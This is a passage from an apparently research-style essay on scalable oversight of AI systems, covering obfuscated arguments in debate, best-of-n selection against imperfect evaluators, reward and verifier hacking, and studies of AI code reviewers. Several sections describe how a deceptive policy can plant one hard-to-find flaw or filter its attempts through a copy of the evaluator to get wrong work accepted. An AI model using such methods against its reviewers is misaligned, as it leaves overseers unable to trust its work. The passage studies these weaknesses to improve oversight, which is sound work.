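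Christiano tried to say exactly what a sufficiently informed evaluator would be in *Towards formalizing universality*. He compares a question-answering system, A, with some other computation, C. To find out what A believes, one asks it. To find out what C believes, one may use any reasonable method of interpretation, for example by inferring from a chess program's moves which positions it takes to be winning. Let 𝔼¹ stand for A's expectations, 𝔼² for C's, and 𝔼 for those of an outside observer. The observer regards A as better informed than C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

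𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

An observer who learns that A and C expect different values will side with A. If C plans to trick A, the observer will not expect the trick to work.

The definition is demanding. Suppose C searches through many programs, finds one that labels past images correctly, and applies it to new images. Even if nobody understands why the program works, its record is a reason to trust it, so A has to know everything the program implies about the new images. Christiano was mainly interested in systems only slightly more powerful than C. One of his candidates was a debate between AI systems that share weights and activations (the network's internal values) with C throughout its training. He wrote that none of his candidates would plausibly meet the definition without some additional mechanism.

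### Obfuscated arguments

In the debate approach to oversight, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which is right. Each debater can break its case into smaller claims, and the debate moves to one that the other side disputes, until the question is simple enough for the judge. Barnes and Christiano tested this with people as the debaters and the judge, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

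The standard example is RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

1. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows that the number is not prime. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use the Miller-Rabin test as their example.
2. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. It picks a number X and offers two claims: there is no prime factor below X, and there is none above X.
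3. The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims is false, but not which.
4. If it did know, it could split the false range in two, pick the false half again, and reach a factor after about 1,024 rounds. It would then have factored the number, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method of doing that on an ordinary computer.

The dishonest debater did almost no work to produce this argument, but finding the error would take a vast amount. Both debaters know the argument is wrong, and the honest one lacks only the computation to show where.

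Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is far easier than finding factors. Failing to find an error in the proof behind the test would then be some evidence that the test works, whereas failing to find a factor would not be evidence that the number is prime. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments, such as those about melting icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one of these questions, and nothing distinguished those arguments from honest ones.

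A debater can argue for a wrong answer by picking a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It asserts that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this for the next step. If the chances are independent, a debater with a wrong answer has only one chance in 1,024 of getting through ten rounds without a false sub-claim. It can then use the false sub-claims as premises, and questioning will not make it reveal them because it does not know which ones they are.

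Honest arguments can also be long and hard to judge. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two, and each had about 30 steps when it was less than half complete. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably an unreasonable requirement. If 30 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 74%.

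The early theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough resources to verify. An evaluator with 1% of the policy's budget can therefore vouch for a much smaller range of conclusions.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how much computation a critic can save by locating an error. Suppose a policy's argument has 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person would take another 1,000 smaller steps. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If a critic can point to the faulty step, the debaters need to expand only that one, for a total of about 2,000 steps. If the critic can tell that one step is wrong but not which, it has to check them all, and the total is again about a million.

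The same post proposes testing whether the policy could know what it claims to know. In the factoring case, the critic multiplies two primes of its own choosing and gives the product to a fresh copy of the policy. If the copy says that a range contains no factor, and the critic knows that it does, the critic has caught it bluffing. This works only if the critic can make up problems to which it secretly holds the answer, and if the policy cannot tell them from real ones. It fails for some problems, such as finding an input whose cryptographic hash meets a fixed target, because making up a solved example is as hard as solving a given one. One reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply conceded that nobody had yet found a useful way to define when two problems are similar enough for that answer to count against the policy.

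### Can an evaluator simply reject what the policy cannot support?

Leike replied that an evaluator can reject a claim without refuting it. People can learn how primality tests work and accept a test's result as evidence, so the RSA example is not a problem for recursive reward modeling. A policy with a reliable intuition that it cannot explain is a harder case. Leike imagined one writing code that depends on a number N being prime, without evidence that it is. The assistant points out that the evidence is missing, and the developers reject the code whether the intuition was right or the policy was trying to insert a bug.

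This lowers the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, but raises the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The developers may have to use slower code or do the task themselves, even though the model had produced a better solution. Researchers call such losses from using a safer method an alignment tax. Leike thought that even a large tax might be tolerable for alignment research, which does not have to compete in a market.

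Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since provided a formal test of this idea. They designed a form of debate in which the evaluator does not need to find the flaw:

1. The policy, as "prover", answers a question and breaks its argument into sub-claims.
2. The evaluator, as "estimator", gives a probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that sub-claim.
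4. At the bottom level, a person judges. The prover earns rewards along the way for correctly saying in which direction the estimator was wrong.

Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only a tenth and the prover gains little. If the prover hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to a hundredth, so the prover can no longer win by making the flaw hard to find.

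Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can at least match any dishonest prover on average, and that an honest prover can win if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing. In their example, two thirds of studies find a drug effective, so critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, which makes ρ equal to 4. If a conclusion needs every one of its sub-claims, ρ equals the number of sub-claims, because one failure is enough to change the conclusion. The theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses this definition.

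The result supports Leike on safety. Unstable arguments lose whether they are true or false, because the protocol cannot distinguish true ones from false ones. The result also confirms a drawback, since some problems have correct solutions but no stable argument for them. For other problems, an honest prover may have to look for a more robust argument. In code review, the prover would have to supply enough reliable tests that the case still stands if the evaluator doubts any one of them.

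The theorem does not rescue an evaluator with a small budget. The researchers describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but they mean this in the sense of complexity theory. Their bound on the number of operations, each of which may call a model of the prover's kind, grows as

q · 2³�q · n · d² / η²

where q is the number of sub-claims at each level, n is the length of the question, d is the number of levels and η is the margin of error. With two sub-claims, ten levels and a margin of 0.1, the part that multiplies n is already 1.28 million. To guarantee that truthful answers win out in training, the margin has to shrink as the debate gets deeper, and each extra level multiplies the bound by at least ρ², or 16 for the drug example. This is an upper limit from a proof, and a trained estimator may need far less. Still, it offers no support for an evaluator that spends less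 than the policy.

Leike's rule is easy to apply when the evidence is plainly missing, as it is for the number N. But an obfuscated argument comes with plenty of evidence, and almost every step that the evaluator inspects is correct. To be safe, the evaluator has to reject all long and delicate arguments, including the true ones, which makes the rule a much greater burden than Leike's example suggests. The rule also fails where good work can't be proved good. For example, nobody can prove that a picture is original, so an evaluator that required such proof would reject every picture.

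### When checking is cheap

An evaluator can use a small fraction of the policy's budget when good work comes with something short that proves it is good, such as a completed grid, a formal proof or a test that only good work passes. It helps if someone has prepared the check in advance and can reuse it. The evaluator must also be able to run the work or see its effects, and the work's quality must not depend on events that left no trace in it.

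Without a decisive test, an evaluator can still rely on random checks if flawed work contains many flaws. If 5% of the steps in a bad argument are wrong, 60 random checks will find at least one error about 95% of the time. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, the same 60 checks will find it 0.6% of the time. Barnes and Christiano reached the same conclusion about debate, where a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search or if it could be wrong only by containing many errors. An honest policy's mistakes may well be spread across many steps, but a deceptive policy can limit itself to a single flaw, which random checks would probably miss in a long argument.

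These conditions can all apply to a single piece of work in different degrees. In the export example, the company wants to know several things about the agent's 140-line change, and the cost of finding out differs for each:

| What the company wants to know | What the evaluator has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is the export faster? | Run the old and new versions on the same data | Minutes, with almost no judgement |
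| Do the existing tests pass? | Run them | The same |
| Does any other script rely on the old order of records? | Find every script that uses the export and read it | Grows with the number of such scripts, not with the agent's five hours |
| Has the agent hidden something harmful? | Consider every way in which the change could do damage | No clear limit, and a rewrite may be cheaper |

A three-minute evaluator that can run code could answer the top two questions. It might answer the third if only a few scripts use the export. For the last, the company couldn't say how much checking was enough until it decided how much it trusts the agent.

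## What happens when the policy submits the best of many attempts?

The coding agent in the export example wrote six versions of its change and submitted the one that passed the tests. Suppose the tests miss 5% of faulty versions. If all six versions are faulty, the chance that at least one passes is 26%, and that chance rises with each faulty version the agent writes. The agent doesn't need to intend any deception for this to happen, because it keeps whatever passes.

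A limit of one submission per task does not stop a policy from selecting among many attempts when the evaluator is a copy of the policy's model. If the policy can start copies of that model, it can run the review privately on its attempts and submit one that passes.

### When the evaluator accepts or rejects

Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, a the rate at which the evaluator accepts right answers, and b its false acceptance rate. If the policy keeps trying until the evaluator accepts something, the share of accepted answers that are right is

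pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Take p = 0.1, a = 0.9 and b = 0.05. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are right and the evaluator accepts 90 of them. The other 900 are wrong and it accepts 45. So 90 of the 135 accepted answers are right, or 67%. That share is the same however many attempts the policy makes, but the number of tasks that end in a wrong answer is not:

| Attempts allowed per task | Right answer delivered | Wrong answer delivered | Nothing delivered |
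|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 6 | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| 64 | 67% | 33% | Almost never |

The evaluator is as accurate in the last row as in the first. With one attempt per task, it rejects most of the policy's wrong answers, so they do no harm. With 64, it accepts an answer on nearly every task, and a third of those answers are wrong.

The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) multiplied by a/b. This evaluator's a/b is 18, so it multiplies the odds by 18 whatever the task. On a task where only one attempt in 100 is right, odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, so only about 15% of accepted answers are right.

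Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones, because the policy can try again. In the first example, if an evaluator accepts 45% of right answers (a = 0.45) and 0.5% of wrong ones, 91% of the answers it accepts are right, though the policy needs more attempts to get one accepted.

Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia shows the effect on real problems. In December 2025, DeepMind ran it on 700 questions listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. An AI screened the answers, which were in ordinary mathematical prose, and human experts graded those that passed. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 13 of the 200 graded solutions (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". The other 187 were failed answers to about 27% of the 700 problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that only five of the 13 seemed to be new solutions, and the other eight were already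 in the literature. It also warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate at proving things, since some of the "open" problems had already been solved. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, which raises p, but the hardest problems people give them have also become harder.

A program that checks formal proofs works differently, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier project that ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős problems that had a formal statement at the time. The agent resolved nine and produced no accepted proof for the other 344, where a weaker evaluator would have accepted some wrong proofs. A model may find a correct argument and fail to put it into formal language, but this is a false alarm, not an accepted wrong proof. With b close to zero, extra attempts do little harm beyond using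 compute, provided that the formal statement expresses the question people meant to ask.

### How many attempts are worth making?

Suppose a wrong delivery does C times as much harm as a right one does good. Each attempt is then worth pa − C(1 − p)b on average, which is 0.09 − 0.045C in the first example. Ignoring compute, the policy in that example should keep trying until the evaluator accepts something if C is below 2, and should not try at all if C is above 2. A limit in between is never best, because every attempt has the same average value in this model.

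Real tasks differ in difficulty, and this changes the answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (*Inference Scaling fLaws*, 2024) studied repeated attempts on two sets of simple programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The benchmarks' ordinary tests were the imperfect evaluator, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. One problem was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned 2.5 into 2, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

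The false acceptance rate rose with the number of attempts because most problems were either easy or hard for a given model. The model solved the easy ones within a few tries, so the problems it was still attempting were mostly hard ones, where the next program to pass was more likely to be wrong than right.

Their mathematical model of this uses figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Of all tasks, 58% are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. Working through the first three attempts gives:

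| Attempt | Chance that a right program passes | Chance that a wrong program passes | Share of accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| Second, if the first failed | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| Third, if both failed | 15% | 21% | 42% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the policy should stop after two attempts, and if it does twice as much harm, after one. If the policy never stops, the share of tasks where it delivers a correct program rises from 56% to 72%, and the share where it delivers a wrong one rises from 11% to 28%. An evaluator should therefore trust an accepted answer less if it came after several rejections, which it can do only if it is told the number of attempts.

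Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. At high enough penalties, it was zero. They also found that many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong.

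These results come from 2024 models writing short programs, and the evaluator was a set of human-written tests with no false alarms. The best number of attempts also varied widely. For Code Llama, the false acceptance rate rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty for errors was low, and the researchers could not explain why. The reasoning about easy and hard tasks should apply to newer models on harder work, but the figure of five attempts should not.

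### Noise and shared bias

Many evaluators give a score, and the policy submits its highest-scoring attempt. Suppose all the attempts are equally good and the evaluator's scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of σ. The top score among 16 attempts will be about 1.8σ too high on average, and among 256 about 2.8σ. If the pass mark is 2σ above the true value, a single attempt passes 2.3% of the time and at least one of 64 passes 77% of the time. This is the winner's curse from auctions, in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most.

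When attempts really do differ in quality, the same search also finds better ones. If both quality and noise follow bell curves, the chosen attempt's lead over the average is part real and part luck. The real share is

(variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the variances are equal, half of the lead in score is a real difference in quality, so more attempts still improve the result, but by less than the score rises.

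The evaluator can reduce noise by judging each attempt several times. Averaging k independent evaluations divides the noise by √k, so four evaluations halve the inflation it causes. But averaging doesn't remove errors that recur every time, such as a preference for long answers. If such a bias varies across attempts with a standard deviation of 0.5σ, then at 256 attempts the total inflation is just over 3σ with one evaluation per attempt and 1.6σ with 16. More evaluations can't bring it below 1.4σ.

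The same distinction matters for accept-or-reject decisions. Suppose the earlier evaluator, with p = 0.1, a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, accepts an answer only if it passes two readings. If errors occur by chance on each reading, b falls to 0.25% and a to 81%, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 67% to 97%. If instead the evaluator always accepts one type of wrong answer, which makes up 5% of all wrong answers, and rejects the rest, b stays at 5% while a still falls to 81%, and the share drops to 64%.

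An evaluator with the same weights as the policy may share its blind spots, in which case copies of the model will make the same mistakes. Sampling many critiques from the evaluator helps with errors that vary from sample to sample, but not with these shared ones.

### When more attempts make the answer worse

Random noise only wastes some of the benefit of searching. A bias that affects the highest scores can reverse it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out when this happens. Let u be an attempt's position in the evaluator's ranking, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best, and let r(u) be the true quality of attempts at that position. The average true quality of the best of n is

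∫₀¹ r(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, nearly all the weight moves to values of u close to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on the top of the ranking. Suppose an attempt's chance of being right equals u, except that the top 5% of scores all go to wrong answers. The success rate is then 45% for one attempt, 62% for the best of four, 39% for the best of 16, and only 3.5% for the best of 64. Without that flaw, the best of 64 would be right 98% of the time. The evaluator would still look excellent in a test on ordinary outputs, since it orders the lower 95% perfectly.

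Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as the number of attempts grows. When it rises and then falls, the best number of attempts for a scoring evaluator is the one at the peak, which they call the hacking threshold. Their method for finding it needs true scores for a sample of outputs, so a developer who has a slow, reliable judge can use that judge's scores to calibrate a fast one. The method doesn't work where nobody can judge the work reliably, which is the situation that scalable oversight is meant for.

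Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the rise and fall directly. They drew up to 512 answers per question from a language model with 3 billion parameters and let a small reward model choose:

| Benchmark | Accuracy at the best number of attempts | Accuracy at 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
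| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and on another question it ranked a short, correct answer 976th. The fall was steepest on BigBench-Hard, where the questions were least like those the reward model could handle.

To remedy this, they subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and a large prediction error marks an answer as unusual. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 attempts was 81.1%, above the old peak. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone reached 22.1%, compared with 11.0% when combined with the reward model, so the reward model's scores were lowering accuracy there. The penalty has a drawback on harder tasks, where the right answer may itself be unusual. Both this study and that of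 Khalaf and colleagues used small evaluators that give a score without reasoning first. A strong model that reasons before it judges should less often give its top scores to bad answers.

The same effect appears in image generation, where researchers can score images with several evaluators and see how selecting for one quality affects the others. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it verifier hacking in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. They generated 96 images for each prompt and kept the one that a single scorer rated highest. Choosing by visual appeal raised the appeal score from 5.79 to 6.38 and lowered the score for matching the prompt from 0.71 to 0.69. Choosing by prompt match raised that score to 0.82 and lowered visual appeal to 5.68. A more efficient search method exploits a narrow evaluator more thoroughly for the same compute. In Riise,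 Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, one such method raised appeal from 6.06 to 7.75 while prompt match fell from 0.71 to 0.67.

The damage was modest, though. A separate language model graded Ma and colleagues' images on five qualities, and it gave higher grades to images found by search than to those made without it, whichever scorer chose them. The highest grade, 88.2 against 84.3 without search, went to images chosen by the average ranking of three scorers. Combining evaluators helps when their biases differ, but the combination also has their faults. On a benchmark that tests only whether the image matches the text, the three scorers together did worse than the best one alone in all six categories, because one of the three was the scorer for visual appeal.

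### How good does the evaluator have to be?

Best-of-n can turn extra attempts into real gains when the evaluator is good. In Riise and colleagues' tests, a scorer trained on human preferences raised accuracy on colours from 0.75 to 0.84, as measured by a separate benchmark, but accuracy on object placement only from 0.26 to 0.27. A larger model that can reason about images raised the placement score to 0.36, but it took 500 milliseconds to judge each image, compared with 25 for the smaller scorer and 800 to make the image. In mathematics, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that best-of-n with a verifier beat a model trained to imitate long solutions at the same token budgets.

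The gains on software engineering have been smaller. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one attempt from each of three models at the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The average attempt solved 76.1%, and the evaluator's choice among the three solved 78.2%. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 84.4%, so the evaluator achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Published best-of-n results often report this perfect-choice figure. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as a measure of how many tasks the attempts cover, since no deployed system can use the hidden tests to choose. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) trained an evaluator to rank an agent's possible next actions. Checking only 3.4% of steps raised the agent's success rate from 75.5% to 77.2%, while checking every step gave no consistent gain.

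These evaluators improved results on average, which is a lower standard than making accepted work trustworthy. The odds formula gives the requirement for the higher standard. The table below assumes that the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and that the developer wants 95% of accepted answers to be right. The last column is the number of wrong answers the evaluator would have to reject, without a mistake, to show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement.

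| Share of attempts that are right | Highest tolerable false acceptance rate | Wrong answers needed to demonstrate it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7% | About 60 |
| 10% | 0.5% | About 570 |
| 1% | 0.05% | About 6,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | About 63,000 |

The requirement on the evaluator is strictest for tasks where the policy rarely succeeds, which are also the tasks where making many attempts is most tempting. An evaluator that is good enough for routine work can be nearly useless on a problem that the policy solves once in 1,000 tries.

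The wrong answers in such a test also have to resemble the ones the evaluator will judge in use. If the policy filters its attempts through a copy of the evaluator, any wrong answer it submits is one the copy accepted, so a false acceptance rate measured on ordinary mistakes will be far too low. Developers can produce suitable test cases by running the search themselves. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) notes that samples found this way can serve as attacks on a verifier, and that developers can then train a more robust verifier on them.

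## How much more does an evaluator catch when it thinks longer?

If an evaluator accepts too many wrong answers, the simplest remedy is to raise its effort setting, so that it thinks longer, calls more tools and writes more before giving a verdict. Several recent experiments measured the effect of changing only this setting while keeping the evaluator's model, instructions and tools the same.

### Three models at three settings

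The most direct test comes from code review. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, review the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort. AI agents had written the patches to fix reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Each reviewer received the problem report and the repository with the patch applied. It could run commands and write its own tests, but had no internet access and never saw the official fix.

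Every patch had passed the ordinary tests of SWE-bench Verified, but some then failed a stronger set of tests. The researchers rechecked all the labels, changed 11, and counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. The wrong patches had already passed one filter, like the attempts a policy submits after testing several in private.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
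|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 2 of 35 | 4.4 cents |
| | Medium | 47% | 2 of 35 | 9.5 cents |
| | High | 45% | 2 of 35 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 2 of 35 | 2.3 cents |
| | Medium | 60% | 3 of 35 | 2.7 cents |
| | High | 49% | 3 of 35 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 2 of 35 | 0.2 cents |
| | Medium | 64% | 7 of 35 | 0.4 cents |
| | High | 51% | 4 of 35 | 0.8 cents |

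All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. The difference was statistically significant for Opus and Haiku and just missed the researchers' threshold for Sonnet. The researchers registered their hypotheses about Opus before collecting data, but the Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory.

Going from medium to high helped Sonnet and Haiku more than Opus. Opus's verdicts at the two settings differed on only three of the 55 wrong patches. At medium it accepted 1.8 percentage points more of them than at high, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 points fewer to 10.8 points more, which is within the 15-point margin that Shen and colleagues had set in advance. Medium cost 20% less than high for Opus, short of the 30% saving they had predicted. Sonnet accepted eight wrong patches at medium that it rejected at high, and two at high that it rejected at medium.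 For Haiku, the counts were 11 and four. Medium cost 39% less than high for Sonnet and 51% less for Haiku, but the researchers could not show that it was as good.

Raising Opus's effort from low to medium cost an extra 41 cents in reviewing for each additional wrong patch caught, and raising it from medium to high cost $2.30. Haiku's last increase in effort cost about 5 cents per additional catch. Opus 5.5 has two higher effort levels that the study did not include, so it may still catch somewhat more wrong patches above high effort.

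Even the best setting is a weak filter. Opus at high effort accepted 94% of correct patches and 45% of wrong ones, so its acceptance roughly doubles the odds that a patch is correct. Acceptance by the illustrative evaluator with a 5% false acceptance rate multiplied those odds by 18. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, about the rate that the stronger tests revealed among Django patches that had passed the ordinary ones, then 83.3% of accepted patches are correct without a reviewer. With Opus as the reviewer, the share is 87.5% at low effort, 90.9% at medium and 91.2% at high.

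### How far to trust the 45%

Some of those acceptances may have been right. The stronger tests are based on the official fix, so they can check for behaviour that the problem report never mentioned. Shen and colleagues had a copy of Opus 5.5 judge whether the report required what each wrong patch's failing test checks. Of the 55 patches, it judged the behaviour required for only 6, not required for 32 and unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test because the researchers had found the fault by reading the code.

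At high effort, Opus accepted one of the six clearly wrong patches and 17 of the 32 doubtful ones. Without the doubtful patches, it accepted 13 of the remaining 23 at low effort and 8 at high, so the actual false acceptance rate may be well below 45%. The 22-point gap between low and high effort is as large as in the full sample, but with so few patches it could be due to chance, which makes the benefit of extra effort less certain than the main table suggests.

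Two of the three authors belong to Trust My Bot, which makes an agent scaffold that passes every code change through an AI reviewer, though their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate does not favor such a product. The analysis's heavy dependence on the models under test is a greater worry. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the doubtful patches, wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper, and the authors corrected the labels after they had the verdicts. However, they checked every label, and the decisions on their hypotheses were the same under the original labels. All the patches came from one repository and contained ordinary mistakes, so the study gives no estimate for a policy trying to deceive its reviewer.

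### What the extra effort changes

At low effort, Opus gave a verdict without thinking in 18 of its 90 reviews, and it accepted the patch every time, including six wrong ones. Medium effort eliminated nearly all of these reviews without thinking and raised the typical number of test runs from one to two. High effort added about 700 tokens of output to a typical Opus review, but no tool calls or test runs. Haiku, which kept improving, nearly doubled its tool calls between medium and high effort, from 4 to 7.5. This suggests that thinking longer helps most when it leads the evaluator to gather more evidence, though the study did not test whether the extra checks caused the better verdicts.

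In many of the remaining failures, the reviewer had noticed the problem. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the written feedback described the defect that made it wrong. Counting both acceptances and rejections, Opus described the defect for 23 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort, 33 at medium and 36 at high, but rejected only 12, 21 and 22 of them because of it. The reviewer may have judged that the report didn't require the missing behaviour, which would often have been reasonable. Whether or not it was, the verdict depended on a decision about what counts as a failure, and a developer can change that decision with clearer instructions as well as with more compute.

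Remembering the official fix did not help either, although the shared-weights argument relies on what a model already knows. When Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the problem reports, it reproduced every distinctive line of the official fix for 38 of 67 problems. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it fully remembered, compared with 31% for the others. The model may be comparing the patch with the fix it remembers and not checking the code properly. Problems with well-known fixes may also be harder to review.

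A larger benchmark points to the same weakness in judgement. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 code changes, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, from 98 open-source repositories. Across six leading models, reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, all the models approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both said it worked as intended. More thinking does not correct this kind of error if the evaluator starts by believing the author.

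### How small can the budget be?

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much a code reviewer could still catch as its budget shrank. They collected issues that an earlier, strong review model had flagged in OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed, then counted how many GPT-5.1-Codex found again at a range of budgets. Even with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used, it recovered a large share of the serious issues. Extra budget mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms.

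This is the best evidence in favour of a low-compute evaluator, but the test set favours small budgets. It contains only issues that an earlier reviewer found and a person recognised. Bugs that only a much longer review would uncover are missing, so a reviewer that reported one would get no credit. The sweep therefore shows how little thinking a reviewer needs to repeat known catches, and it probably underestimates what more thinking adds.

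In the sweep, the reviewer also caught more of the known issues in human-written code than in code written by Codex at every budget, and its recall fell faster on the Codex-written code as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. Another possible reason is that a coding model fixes the mistakes it can easily spot before it submits its work, so those that remain are the ones a copy of it would also miss at a glance. If so, a small budget reduces recall the most when the evaluator and the policy are the same model, which is the arrangement the shared-weights argument supports.

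Figures from everyday use fit the same pattern. When the reviewer commented on changes written entirely by Codex, people altered the code after 46% of the comments, compared with 53% for human-written changes. That gap could also arise because people respond differently to comments on code they did not write.

Yang and colleagues tested a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, across a wider range of effort settings. They counted a bug as caught if it appeared among the reviewer's five most important comments. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share caught rose from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. The gain averaged 4.6 points per doubling of cost, but the last step, from extra-high to maximum effort, raised the share only from about 56% to 57%.

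Claude Opus 5, a much larger model, caught 71.9% of the bugs at an average cost of $2.97 per review, more than gpt-5.6-luna caught at any effort setting. Changing the instructions was a cheaper way to improve results. The standard prompt asks for only the important findings, and when the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a comprehensive list instead, it caught 5.8 percentage points more bugs for 10% more money. The same change did almost nothing for Opus 5, which already reported more findings without being asked. The benchmark counts only known bugs and does not penalise false alarms, so part of any gain could come from simply reporting more findings.

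### One long judgement or many quick ones

A developer can spend a larger budget on one long review or on many short ones. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on mathematical proofs. The comparison used 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 problems from recent olympiads and other competitions. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps, and they counted a step as wrong if it followed from an earlier mistake. An evaluator then had to say whether each step was correct.

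The score is the harmonic mean of two rates:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

where A is the share of correct steps that the evaluator accepts and R is the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. The harmonic mean punishes an imbalance. An evaluator that accepts 95% of correct steps but rejects only 20% of incorrect ones scores 33, and one that accepts everything scores 0. The weak evaluators on this benchmark failed in just that way, marking nearly every step as correct.

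Raising the effort setting from low to high improved all three models that the researchers tried:

| Evaluator | Score at low effort | Score at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | About 76 | 85.8 |

OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B beat gpt-oss-120B at low effort by more than nine points, so thinking longer helped the smaller model more than being six times larger would have.

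The researchers then tried to match that gain with many quick judgements. They had gpt-oss-20B judge each solution 32 times at low effort, sampled groups of 4 to 16 of these judgements, and took a majority vote on every step. The score was almost the same as for a single low-effort judgement. Pandit and colleagues suggested that several rushed readings cannot replace one careful one because each step of a proof depends on those before it, which makes checking a sequential task.

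The voting rule is another possible explanation, because a majority vote strengthens whatever a quick reading usually concludes, which for a lenient evaluator is "correct". If a quick reading has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error, a majority of 15 readings will notice it only about 5% of the time.

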